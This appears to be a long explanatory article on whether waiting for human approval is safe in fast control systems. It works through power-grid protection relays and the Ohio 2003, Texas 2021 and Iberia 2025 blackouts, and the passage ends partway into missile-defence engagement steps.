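# When human approval is too slow to be safe: power grids, missile defence and market halts

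## When is waiting for human approval dangerous?

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the US destroyer Gravely before the ship's automated gun destroyed it, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying at about 300 metres a second covers a mile in roughly five seconds. An officer who had to notice an alarm, work out what it meant and give permission to fire could easily have taken that long.

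A standard safeguard in automated systems is to have a person approve an action before the machine takes it. The delay is usually trivial, but some dangers, such as short circuits on power grids, incoming rockets and runaway prices on stock exchanges, can cause harm within seconds or fractions of a second. In these cases, waiting for approval can allow the harm that the action would have prevented. Removing the person is also dangerous, because a machine that acts immediately will do so even when its reading is wrong.

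### The latency condition

Engineers describe these systems as control loops. A sensor measures the state of the world, a person or computer decides what to do, equipment carries it out, and the sensor measures the result, which starts the next round. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) call such a loop closed because one can start at any point and work round to the same place.

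Putting a person into the deciding step adds a delay, the approval latency: the time from the moment a system asks for permission to the moment the permission takes effect. The loop gives protection only if

sensing time + approval latency + action time < deadline

The deadline is the latest moment at which a protective action can still prevent the harm, measured from when the threat first becomes detectable. Action time runs until the action takes effect, so for a gun it includes the flight of the shells. The person's time budget is the deadline minus sensing time and action time.

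For the ship, suppose for illustration that the radar takes one second to confirm a real target and the gun takes two seconds to aim and hit. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers a mile in 5.4 seconds, which leaves the operator 2.4 seconds to decide. In practice the operator would have less time, because wreckage from a missile destroyed at the last moment can still hit the ship. If the radar detected the missile at five miles, the operator would have about 24 seconds by the same calculation, so designers often gain more from earlier detection than from faster operators.

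There can be time for human approval when the threat is slower. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, gives rough times for each step a crew takes to engage a target with Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. The study is an MIT course presentation, so its numbers deserve only limited weight. It allows 20 seconds for radar and other sensors to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, while an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flies for three to four minutes. On these figures, there is time for a human decision, but the interceptor must also reach the target within those few minutes, and the total assumes that the warning comes at launch and the crew faces only one missile.

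### How long a person takes

To approve an action, a person has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose an answer, communicate it to whoever carries it out, and make the physical movement. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) divide the process in nearly the same way in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. They add a stage for getting hands and feet back to the controls and leave out communication, because the driver doesn't need to tell anyone else.

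Noticing a signal and moving in response take very little time on their own. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for monitor and mouse delays.

People take longer to react when they have to choose a response. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion test, held on the same day, in which 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers pressed one button for a blue P and another for a blue F, an orange P or an orange F. Their mean was 550 milliseconds, so telling the letters apart and picking the button added about a third of a second. The same paper lists means of 475 and 556 milliseconds for an earlier four-button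 test on two kinds of equipment.

Both results are closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of what an operator would do. The participants had practised, they had no other task, and the next signal was never more than a few seconds away. An operator may have sat for an hour in front of a screen on which nothing happened. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep effective watch on such a display for more than about half an hour. Designers often make operators keep a log to counter this, but it doesn't help much because people can write the entries without thinking about what they mean.

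Understanding the situation is the slow part of human approval. The best measurements of it come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to the request across 520 cases from the literature, with the means of individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

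Liang and colleagues stress that the distribution of response times has a long tail of slow responses. A time budget that suits the average driver therefore leaves many others without enough time. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in one simulator experiment took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over the car, even without an emergency. The researchers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, advised designers to look at the whole range. Nuclear and chemical engineers set minimum times for operators for a similar reason.

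A driver who has touched the brake may still not understand what is happening on the road. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. Regaining full control takes even longer. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), drivers at 70 miles an hour took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*.

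Someone who only has to say yes or no needs less time than these figures, because they don't have to steer anything, but they still need the seconds it takes to understand the situation. An approver who says yes before understanding it delays the response and adds very little judgement.

One reasonable objection is that people hurry when they must. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Measured takeover times therefore partly depend on how much time drivers had, and some of the longest are a poor guide to how fast people can act in an emergency. But hurrying can make takeovers worse. Among the studies that *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* collects, one found that reactions were fastest with 3 seconds of warning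 and safest with 7, and another found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Some machines give people too little time to respond, even if they hurry. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars signalled the driver to take over 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Woods's volunteers took about that long to choose between two mouse buttons with their fingers already on the mouse.

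Communication can take longer than any other part of the approval process. In a Patriot crew, one officer decides and an assistant fires, so the decision has to pass from one to the other within the same control station. A controller on Earth correcting a distant spacecraft faces a signal delay of several minutes to several hours, which training cannot shorten.

### What happens when nobody answers

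Designers can give people control over a machine's actions in several ways. In approval mode, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if a person approves. In veto mode, it acts unless a person stops it in time. In automatic mode, it acts when conditions that people set in advance are met.

These modes fall in the middle and upper part of a ten-level scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In a later version of the scale, printed by Hawley and colleagues, the operator does everything at level 1. The computer offers a set of options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and suggests a single one at level 4. Level 5 is approval mode and level 6 is veto mode. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the operator, and the levels differ mostly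 in how much it reports afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the operator altogether.

| Mode | Level | What the machine does | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 | Proposes an action and waits for a yes | It does nothing |
| Veto | 6 | Prepares an action and allows a limited time to stop it | It acts |
| Automatic | 7 to 10 | Acts when the preset conditions hold | It acts, since it needs no answer |

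Product labels don't always follow this division. The crew can still halt an engagement in Patriot's "automatic" mode, so by these definitions it is a veto mode. Bertuccelli calls approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception", which are also common terms.

Approval and veto produce the same results when the operator is alert and has plenty of time, but they differ when the answer is late. Let F(b) be the share of occasions on which the operator answers within the b seconds available. In approval mode, a share 1 − F(b) of real threats get through because the operator's yes comes too late, however good their judgement is. In veto mode, the same share of the machine's false readings lead to action because the no comes too late. If the operator is late one time in ten, approval mode lets through at least a tenth of real threats, and veto mode acts on at least a tenth of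 false readings. This assumes that the operator is equally slow with real threats and false readings, which is probably optimistic, because confusing cases take the longest to think about.

As the time a person has to respond shrinks towards zero, a system that requires approval ends up never acting, and one that allows a veto ends up acting automatically while the person watches. A two-second veto window may satisfy a rule that a person must be able to intervene, but it would have been too short for most of the drivers in the takeover studies.

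### Two ways to be wrong

A missed action is a failure to counter a real threat or fault before the deadline. A false action is a protective action taken against the wrong target, or when there was no real threat or fault. Every system in the later sections accepts more risk of one to reduce the risk of the other.

A machine with a single threshold shows the trade-off most clearly. If it acts on weak evidence, it will catch nearly every real threat but also respond to some harmless things that resemble one. If it requires stronger evidence, it will make fewer false responses but miss more threats. Time works in a similar way, because a later decision can draw on more evidence but leaves less time to act. Even in the letter test, slower participants tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.32). Unlike moving the threshold, a better sensor or a better-trained operator can reduce both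 kinds of error at once.

Whether a missed action or a false one is worse depends on what the system protects. Bertuccelli estimates that failing to launch a Patriot could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The comparison is crude and leaves out how often each error occurs, which engineers have to include when they compare expected losses. It still helps explain why a crew under missile attack would choose the faster mode. Hawley and colleagues, by contrast, call it totally unacceptable to let a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent. A false launch would be so much worse than a delay that approval mode is clearly the better choice.

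Approval mode doesn't eliminate false actions either. The operator usually relies on the machine's own displays, so if the machine has labelled an aircraft as hostile, the operator judges an aircraft already marked hostile. With three seconds to decide and no other source of information, the operator will tend to agree with the machine. Hawley and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts those decisions.

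### Control before and after the moment of action

When human approval at the moment of action would take too long, people can still control what the machine does by making their decisions earlier. Thomas Sheridan came to this idea through the problem of controlling spacecraft, which people on the ground could not steer in real time. He proposed that they set the goals and the onboard computer handle the details, an arrangement he called supervisory control. He listed five tasks for the human supervisor: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Of these, only monitoring and intervening have to fit within the deadline.

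People exercise real control when they set the conditions for automatic action. They can take weeks to decide which targets a weapon may engage, or at what current a switch must open, and can consult others and test the result. A crew can also choose when to hand over control. Hawley and colleagues describe a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer, and the operator makes that choice while there is still time to decide.

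Deciding early requires a person to imagine the cases in advance, and the machine will apply the preset conditions even to a case that nobody imagined. Over time, operators who only supervise also lose track of the situation and lose their skills, so they are least able to step in when the preset conditions fail. Hawley and colleagues report that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that designers should account for the need for active human participation even where full automation would in theory perform better. That argument is strongest where operators have time to participate, since an operator with 2.4 seconds to decide can't judge a situation that takes ten seconds to understand.

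Control afterwards means stopping an action under way or reversing a completed one, and its usefulness varies greatly between systems. A switch that has cut off a healthy power line can close again, so the mistake causes only an interruption. If an interceptor hits a friendly aircraft, the damage cannot be reversed, although a crew that notices the error can still stop the next launch.

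## Why do power grids disconnect faults without asking an operator?

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can throw a nearby power station out of step with the rest of the grid in about a quarter of a second. An operator would need roughly that long just to press a button when a light came on. Grid engineers therefore use protection relays, devices that measure current and voltage and trigger a switch, called a circuit breaker, to disconnect faulty equipment. Relays work automatically, so nobody approves each disconnection, which engineers call a trip.

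### Why a short circuit makes generators speed up

In a power station, steam, gas or water drives a turbine, which turns the rotor of a generator. The grid resists this turning because it takes mechanical effort to send electrical power out. Normally, the turbine's push and the grid's resistance balance, and all the generators on a grid turn in step.

A short circuit close to the station upsets the balance. The voltage at the fault drops almost to zero, so hardly any useful power can get past it, however large the current. The turbine keeps driving the rotor because its valves can't close in a fraction of a second. The rotor speeds up, as a car engine does when the driver presses the clutch without releasing the accelerator.

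Engineers describe the rotor's position by an angle, δ, which measures how far it runs ahead of the rest of the grid. The electrical power that the generator sends out depends on this angle:

Pe = Pmax sin δ

Pmax is the most power that the connection can carry. As the rotor moves ahead, the grid pulls it back harder, up to an angle of 90 degrees. Beyond that the pull weakens, and eventually it can't hold the rotor against the turbine. The generator then falls out of step with the grid, power surges back and forth between the two, and the generator's own protection has to disconnect it.

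The swing equation, which is Newton's second law applied to a spinning rotor, gives the acceleration:

(2H/ω) × d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here Pm is the mechanical power from the turbine, and engineers express both powers as fractions of a common rating. The grid's frequency, ω, is 2π × 60, or 377, radians per second in North America. The inertia constant H is the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the generator's rated power. If H is 5 seconds, the rotor holds enough energy to supply the generator's full output for five seconds.

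### How long a fault can last

For example, a generator with H = 5 seconds on a 60 Hz grid might receive mechanical power of 0.8. Its connection can transfer at most 1.6 before and after the fault, and nothing during it. Before the fault, 0.8 = 1.6 sin δ0, so the starting angle δ0 is 30 degrees.

During the fault Pe is zero and the acceleration is constant, as it is for a falling stone. Integrating the swing equation twice gives the angle after t seconds:

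δ = δ0 + ωPm t²/(4H)

The next step is to find how large the angle can get before disconnecting the fault no longer helps. Multiplying the swing equation by the rotor's speed relative to the grid, and integrating once, gives

(H/ω) × (dδ/dt)² = ∫ (Pm − Pe) dδ

The left side measures the rotor's extra kinetic energy, and the right side is an area on a graph of power against angle. During the fault, the rotor gains energy represented by the area Pm(δc − δ0), where δc is the angle at which the breaker opens. After the breaker opens, the grid draws more power than the turbine supplies, so the rotor gives that energy back. This can continue only until the angle reaches 180° − δ0, here 150 degrees, where the outgoing power has fallen to Pm again. If the rotor is still moving ahead at that point, it will not return to synchronism with the grid.

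At the limit, the energy gained exactly equals the energy that the grid can take back. Engineers call this the equal-area criterion:

Pm(δc − δ0) = ∫ (Pmax sin δ − Pm) dδ, from δc to π − δ0

which simplifies to

cos δc = (Pm/Pmax)(π − 2δ0) − cos δ0

For this generator, cos δc = 0.5 × 2.094 − 0.866 = 0.181, so the critical angle is about 79.6 degrees. Putting that angle into the formula for the fault period gives the critical clearing time, the longest the fault can last before the generator loses step:

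t = √(4H(δc − δ0)/(ωPm)) = √(4 × 5 × 0.865/(377 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.24 seconds

That is 14 cycles of the alternating current. By then the rotor is turning less than 2 percent too fast, but it has too much energy for the grid to absorb. Someone who took 231 milliseconds to press a button, the average in the simple reaction test, would leave the breaker less than a hundredth of a second to open.

Other plausible values still leave too little time for a person to act. Doubling the inertia raises the limit only to 0.34 seconds, because the limit grows with the square root of the inertia constant H. Running the generator at half the power raises it to about 0.47 seconds. Disconnecting a faulty line usually weakens the connection, which lowers the limit. If the peak transfer after the fault were 1.2 instead of 1.6, the limit would drop to 0.18 seconds.

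NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, part of an Indian university course, simulates a similar case on a 50 Hz grid. The generator recovers if power transfer returns after 0.253 seconds but loses step if it returns after 0.2531 seconds. The model leaves out damping and many other details, so a real grid probably wouldn't have such a sharp cutoff.

European law requires grid operators to do this calculation. *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, quotes the rule that an operator must ensure its protection clears a fault in less than the critical time if the fault could make a wide area unstable. This is the latency condition applied to a relay instead of a person. Some operators compare the critical time with a standard clearing time, such as 150 milliseconds, while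 others use the actual clearing time of the installed equipment, including communication between relays and the opening of the breaker.

In the example, if a breaker opened at 150 milliseconds, the rotor would be at about 49 degrees. It would swing on to about 75 degrees and then turn back, well short of the limit. The operators ENTSO-E surveyed put the accuracy of their calculations at 5 to 10 milliseconds. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, some add a fixed 50 milliseconds to the clearing time and some assume the worst starting conditions. Others add no extra margin. Most of these studies take place outside the control room, from a month to ten years ahead.

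### How a distance relay works

The most common relay on transmission lines, the distance relay, divides the voltage it measures by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has an impedance of 40 ohms from end to end. Under a normal load of 1,000 amperes, the relay would measure about 200 ohms. A solid short circuit halfway along the line would lower the reading to about 20 ohms, the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault. Impedance grows with length, so the reading also gives the distance to the fault.

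The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes three zones in which each relay detects faults. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 percent of the line, and the relay trips immediately for a fault there. Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, with a short delay so that a relay closer to the fault can act first. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and has a longer delay, as a backup in case the relays or breakers further along fail.

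Engineers commonly set the delay at about a third to half a second for zone 2 and at a second or more for zone 3. Both are longer than the 0.24 seconds in the example, so a generator near the fault might lose step before the delay ended. On important lines, engineers therefore connect the relays at the two ends by a communication channel, which lets both breakers open almost together. Some European operators use the critical clearing time to decide whether a line needs one set of relays and channels or two.

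A breaker can also stick after the relay has ordered it to open. Backup protection then opens all the neighbouring breakers, which clears the fault but disconnects healthy equipment too. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, a breaker failure at a substation in West Akron, Ohio, opened the five lines still working there. Backup is also slower, because it acts only after the first breaker has had time to open. ENTSO-E warns that for very large generators, of around 1,000 megawatts, the usual scheme may take longer than the critical clearing time, and not all operators include this case in their studies.

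### Failing to trip or tripping wrongly

Relay engineers call a relay dependable if it trips when it should, and secure if it doesn't trip when it shouldn't.

Adding relays can reduce missed faults but increase wrong trips, or the reverse. Suppose each relay misses one fault in a hundred and trips wrongly in one of every hundred disturbances that resemble a fault. If relays fail independently, the error rates for several relays together are:

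| Arrangement | Misses a fault | Trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The arrangement in the last row avoids the trade-off only if the relays fail independently. Three relays with the same unsuitable setting will all make the same error.

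Grid engineers would generally rather have a relay trip a healthy line than miss a fault. A missed fault can outlast the critical clearing time and cause the grid to lose a power station. The grid can usually carry the load without the healthy line, since engineers design it to survive the loss of any single major component.

The record of errors fits this preference. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* studied data from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, and found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation. NERC also calculates a misoperation rate for each region, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations. In the western region, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard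 Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations during the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the Midwest's rate was nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years, and that the regional body expected a similar figure for 2025.

Relays work unsupervised and make an error in every 17 to 23 operations, but that rate leaves out all the hours in which they correctly did nothing. If an operator with perfect judgement had needed to approve each trip in the western region that quarter, the operator would have prevented at most 53 errors and delayed more than a thousand correct operations.

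Relay errors matter most when something else has already gone wrong. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that NERC found misoperations in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events it recorded for 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. These shares partly reflect selection, because a false trip that causes no trouble is unlikely to be recorded as an event. Still, a grid that can safely lose any one line may not be able to lose a second, and relays receive their most confusing readings during disturbances.

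### What machines do and what operators do

Short circuits are the fastest danger to a grid. An imbalance between generation and demand usually develops more slowly. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, rotors all over the grid slow down and the frequency falls. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report on a crisis in Texas by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, describes a series of responses, each slower and more deliberate than the last.

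Governors on individual generators respond within seconds, opening the turbine valves further when the frequency drops. Automatic generation control, a central computer system, then adjusts the output of several power stations to bring the frequency back to normal. Operators act after that. They can start more generators, call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use, or order load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

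Load shedding can also happen automatically. In Texas, relays cut off the first 5 percent of demand if the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. According to FERC and NERC, operators usually handle a slow decline in frequency, and relays take over if it falls too fast for operators to respond.

| Response | What sets it off | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | A short circuit | Fractions of a second, longer for backup |
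| Generator governors | A change in frequency | Seconds |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency or voltage below a preset level | Usually fractions of a second after the threshold |
| Automatic generation control | A remaining imbalance | Seconds to minutes |
| Operators | Low reserves, overloads or a slow decline | Minutes |

This arrangement gives people the decisions that need the most judgement and allow the most time, such as how many customers to cut off and for how long. It assumes that operators know what is happening on the grid while they still have minutes to act, and that the automatic responses react to the quantity that is getting out of control.

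### Ohio, 2003: an hour without load shedding

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had about an hour to prevent the blackout. Three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and failed, the first at 15:05 and the third at 15:41. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After the first failure, reliability rules gave the company 30 minutes to reduce the load on its lines so that one more would not overload them.

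The operators did nothing because they didn't know the grid was failing. Their alarm software had stopped working at 14:14. A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had tripped, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarms and saw no problem. The operator of a nuclear plant called three times to report voltage swings, and warned in the last call that the plant was close to disconnecting. The control room had no large wall map of the grid that might have shown the pattern, and operators rarely told each other what callers had reported. The shift supervisor didn't tell his manager that they seemed to be losing the system until about 15:45.

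About 20 minutes later, at 16:05:57, a fourth 345-kilovolt line, from Sammis to Star, tripped. The Task Force regards this as the point when a local problem became a regional one. According to its modelling, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before then would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of normal and could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for shedding load this way, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand.

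The operators probably could not have shed enough load in those last 20 minutes. The company could disconnect few of its customers by remote control, and its emergency plan relied on sending staff out to operate switches. The amount it needed to cut was also growing quickly as more lines failed. An automatic scheme that responded to low voltage would not have needed a working alarm or a telephone call. But with better information, operators would have had enough time at 15:05, so this part of the disaster is poor evidence that they are too slow to shed load. Waiting for approval caused little of the delay, because nobody got as far as considering the action.

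Relays then made things worse. The Sammis–Star line had no short circuit, but it was carrying about 20 percent more current than its rating, at a depressed voltage. At a voltage like that at Star, 0.908 of normal, the ratio of voltage to current would be 0.908/1.2, or about 76 percent of its value at full rated load and normal voltage. That was low enough to trigger the relay as if there were a fault. Disconnecting the line forced its current onto other lines, where the same thing happened.

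Zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with similar settings, tripped many of the key lines that disconnected in the next few minutes. Zone 3 reaches furthest, so its impedance threshold is the highest and the closest to the readings that a heavy load produces. Zone 3 is meant to protect the grid when a breaker far down the line fails, but here it disconnected working lines that the grid needed. The Task Force concludes that these trips sped up the cascade and reduced the time in which operators elsewhere might have contained it.

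Operators would have had little time to act anyway. The grid settled after each of the first trips, but a wave of disconnections began at 16:10:36, less than five minutes after Sammis–Star. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline. According to the inquiry, people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. It also found that automatic separation helped in some places. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces split off together, and generation and demand there came back into balance.

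Tziouvaras (2006), in *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances*, explains that overloads and surges of power between generators can bring the impedance reading inside a relay's zones. He notes that relays which compare the current at the two ends of a line are immune to these surges. Current that enters a healthy line at one end comes out at the other, however large it is, whereas a short circuit diverts some of it. These relays don't have to infer a fault from low impedance, so they can be less prone to false trips without being slower. But they can't back up the next line as zone 3 does, which is one reason engineers still have to choose zone 3 settings carefully.

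### Texas, 2021: four and a half minutes to spare

Operators did shed load in time on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold was shutting down power stations across Texas. The state's main grid has no synchronous connection to its neighbours, so ERCOT, the organisation that runs it, had to bring supply and demand back into balance with its own resources. FERC and NERC reconstruct the night almost minute by minute.

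By 1:20 a.m., with reserves nearly gone, ERCOT ordered local grid companies to cut off customers using 1,000 megawatts. The frequency returned to 60 Hz within six minutes, but more generators then failed, and it began falling again at 1:35.

| Time | Frequency | Load shedding ordered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
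| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising | 10,500 MW |

At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz, which started nine-minute timers in the protective relays of many generators. These relays disconnect a generator if the frequency stays low for too long, because that can damage its turbine. If the timers had run out, about 17,000 more megawatts of generation would have tripped, probably blacking out the whole grid. The frequency climbed back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

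Automatic load shedding was barely triggered, because its first stage was set for 59.3 Hz and the lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz. About 276 megawatts of customer load tripped anyway because the frequency was so close to the threshold. For most of those four minutes, the frequency was in a narrow band where the generators' timers were running but the main automatic defence had not started, so only the operators' orders could bring the grid out of it.

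This is good evidence that people can do emergency load shedding when the decline takes minutes and they understand what is happening. ERCOT's operators had watched their reserves shrink for hours and had a procedure for each level. They were slower than a machine would have been. The frequency had been falling for about ten minutes before the order at 1:45, and each order took more minutes to have its full effect. But the operators could judge how much to cut as the situation changed. If generators had failed faster, the frequency would have crossed 59.3 Hz and relays would have automatically cut off the first 5 percent of demand.

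ERCOT's load shedding seriously harmed customers. It reached 20,000 megawatts that evening, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power at some point during the cold spell, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died in the wider event, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Power companies had planned to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods, but struggled to do so at this scale because they had to spare hospitals and other critical sites and keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic load shedding. They ended up cutting some of those reserved circuits by hand, which left less load to shed automatically if the frequency fell again.

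Some of the power cuts hit facilities that supplied natural gas to power stations, because nobody had identified those facilities as critical beforehand. More time at 1:50 a.m. would hardly have corrected this mistake, because the operators who ordered the cuts relied on lists that others had drawn up long before. FERC and NERC could not establish how many of the power failures at such facilities came from load shedding, because the weather was also cutting off power.

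### Spain and Portugal, 2025: the wrong automatic defence

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with voltage that was too high. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, while supplying it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

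ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how quickly the voltage rose out of control in the Iberian blackout. At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped near Granada. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation that had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher, which led to further disconnections. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of sync with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and their alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these trips. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* reports that Spain needed almost 16 hours to restore its supply and Portugal about 12.

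Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but failed to stop the collapse. It was built for a shortage of generation, when frequency falls and cutting off customers restores the balance between supply and demand. By the time the frequency fell, generators were already disconnecting because of high voltage, and cutting off customers doesn't lower voltage. It probably raised the voltage further, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and power lines supply more of it when they are lightly loaded. The panel's diagram of causes includes the loss of reactive power absorption by both customers and generators.

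Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had similarly said in a report the previous June that the defences activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this nature. The company had an obvious interest in saying that its equipment worked. The panel's agreement carries more weight because experts from two unaffected operators, in Austria and Hungary, led its 49 members.

Several things that could have held the voltage down were too slow or didn't respond to voltage at all. Many solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and the rules didn't specify how quickly the stations had to respond.

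The remaining tool for controlling voltage was the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power, which operators in Spain switched on and off by hand. Earlier that day, operators had disconnected reactors to raise the voltage when it fell during oscillations on the grid. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have helped, but the panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect it in time. Spain had left voltage control partly to people on the assumption that voltage changes slowly, but that day a manageable problem became a collapse in less than half a minute.

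The generators' protection settings also left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. Many protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid. A relay that disconnects a solar plant at high voltage may correctly protect the plant's equipment but still harm the rest of the grid. As with the overloaded lines in Ohio, each relay relied only on local measurements and a setting that someone had chosen for local reasons.

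*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the final report's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of step. Some commentators had blamed the collapse on a lack of inertia, since solar panels have no heavy rotors. More inertia slows changes in rotor speed and frequency, but it does not absorb reactive power.

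The panel mostly recommends more automation. It says generators should adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, engineers should review the settings at which plants disconnect, and countries should modernise their defence plans to handle fast voltage changes. It considers all of this technically feasible already.

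## How do missile and rocket defences divide decisions between crew and machine?

An object approaching on a missile defence radar may be a friendly aircraft, a kind of problem that power grids mostly avoid. Armed forces therefore involve people more closely in decisions to fire than grid companies do in their emergency decisions. How closely depends mainly on how many seconds people have to respond to the threat.

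Navies divided the decision to open fire among crew members before they could share it with computers. Under a Second World War gunnery doctrine of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, a ship's captain was responsible for opening fire but was to delegate that responsibility to subordinates when time was short. Modern crews can also delegate it to a machine.

### From detection to a second shot

An engagement starts with detection. The radar sweeps the sky, and a computer picks out echoes that might matter. It then joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and direction. People rarely take part in detection or tracking, except to choose which areas the radar searches and which it ignores.

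The computer classifies the track as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or something else by comparing its speed, height and path with those of known types. Ballistic missiles are usually the easiest to recognise, since few other objects fall so fast from so high. A cruise missile can look much like a low-flying aircraft.

Classification establishes what the object is, and identification establishes whose it is. Many systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which they send out a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A crew can add information that the computer lacks, such as a call from headquarters about aircraft returning to base. Patriot crews choose whether the computer or an operator identifies objects, and a separate setting controls firing.

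Next, the computer ranks the threats, often by how soon they will arrive, and pairs each one with a launcher or gun that can reach it. Depending on the mode, it then fires only if the crew approves, fires unless the crew objects, or fires without waiting for the crew. Afterwards the radar shows whether the target has broken up, and the crew or the computer decides whether to shoot again.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, splits this sequence into 17 steps and uses the ten-level scale of automation to suggest who should do each one. The computer would update tracks entirely by itself (level 10), and classify targets and then inform the operator (level 7). A person would approve the attack and any second shot (level 5). A person would also choose between the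 available attacks and check how close friendly forces were, with the computer only narrowing down the options (level 3).

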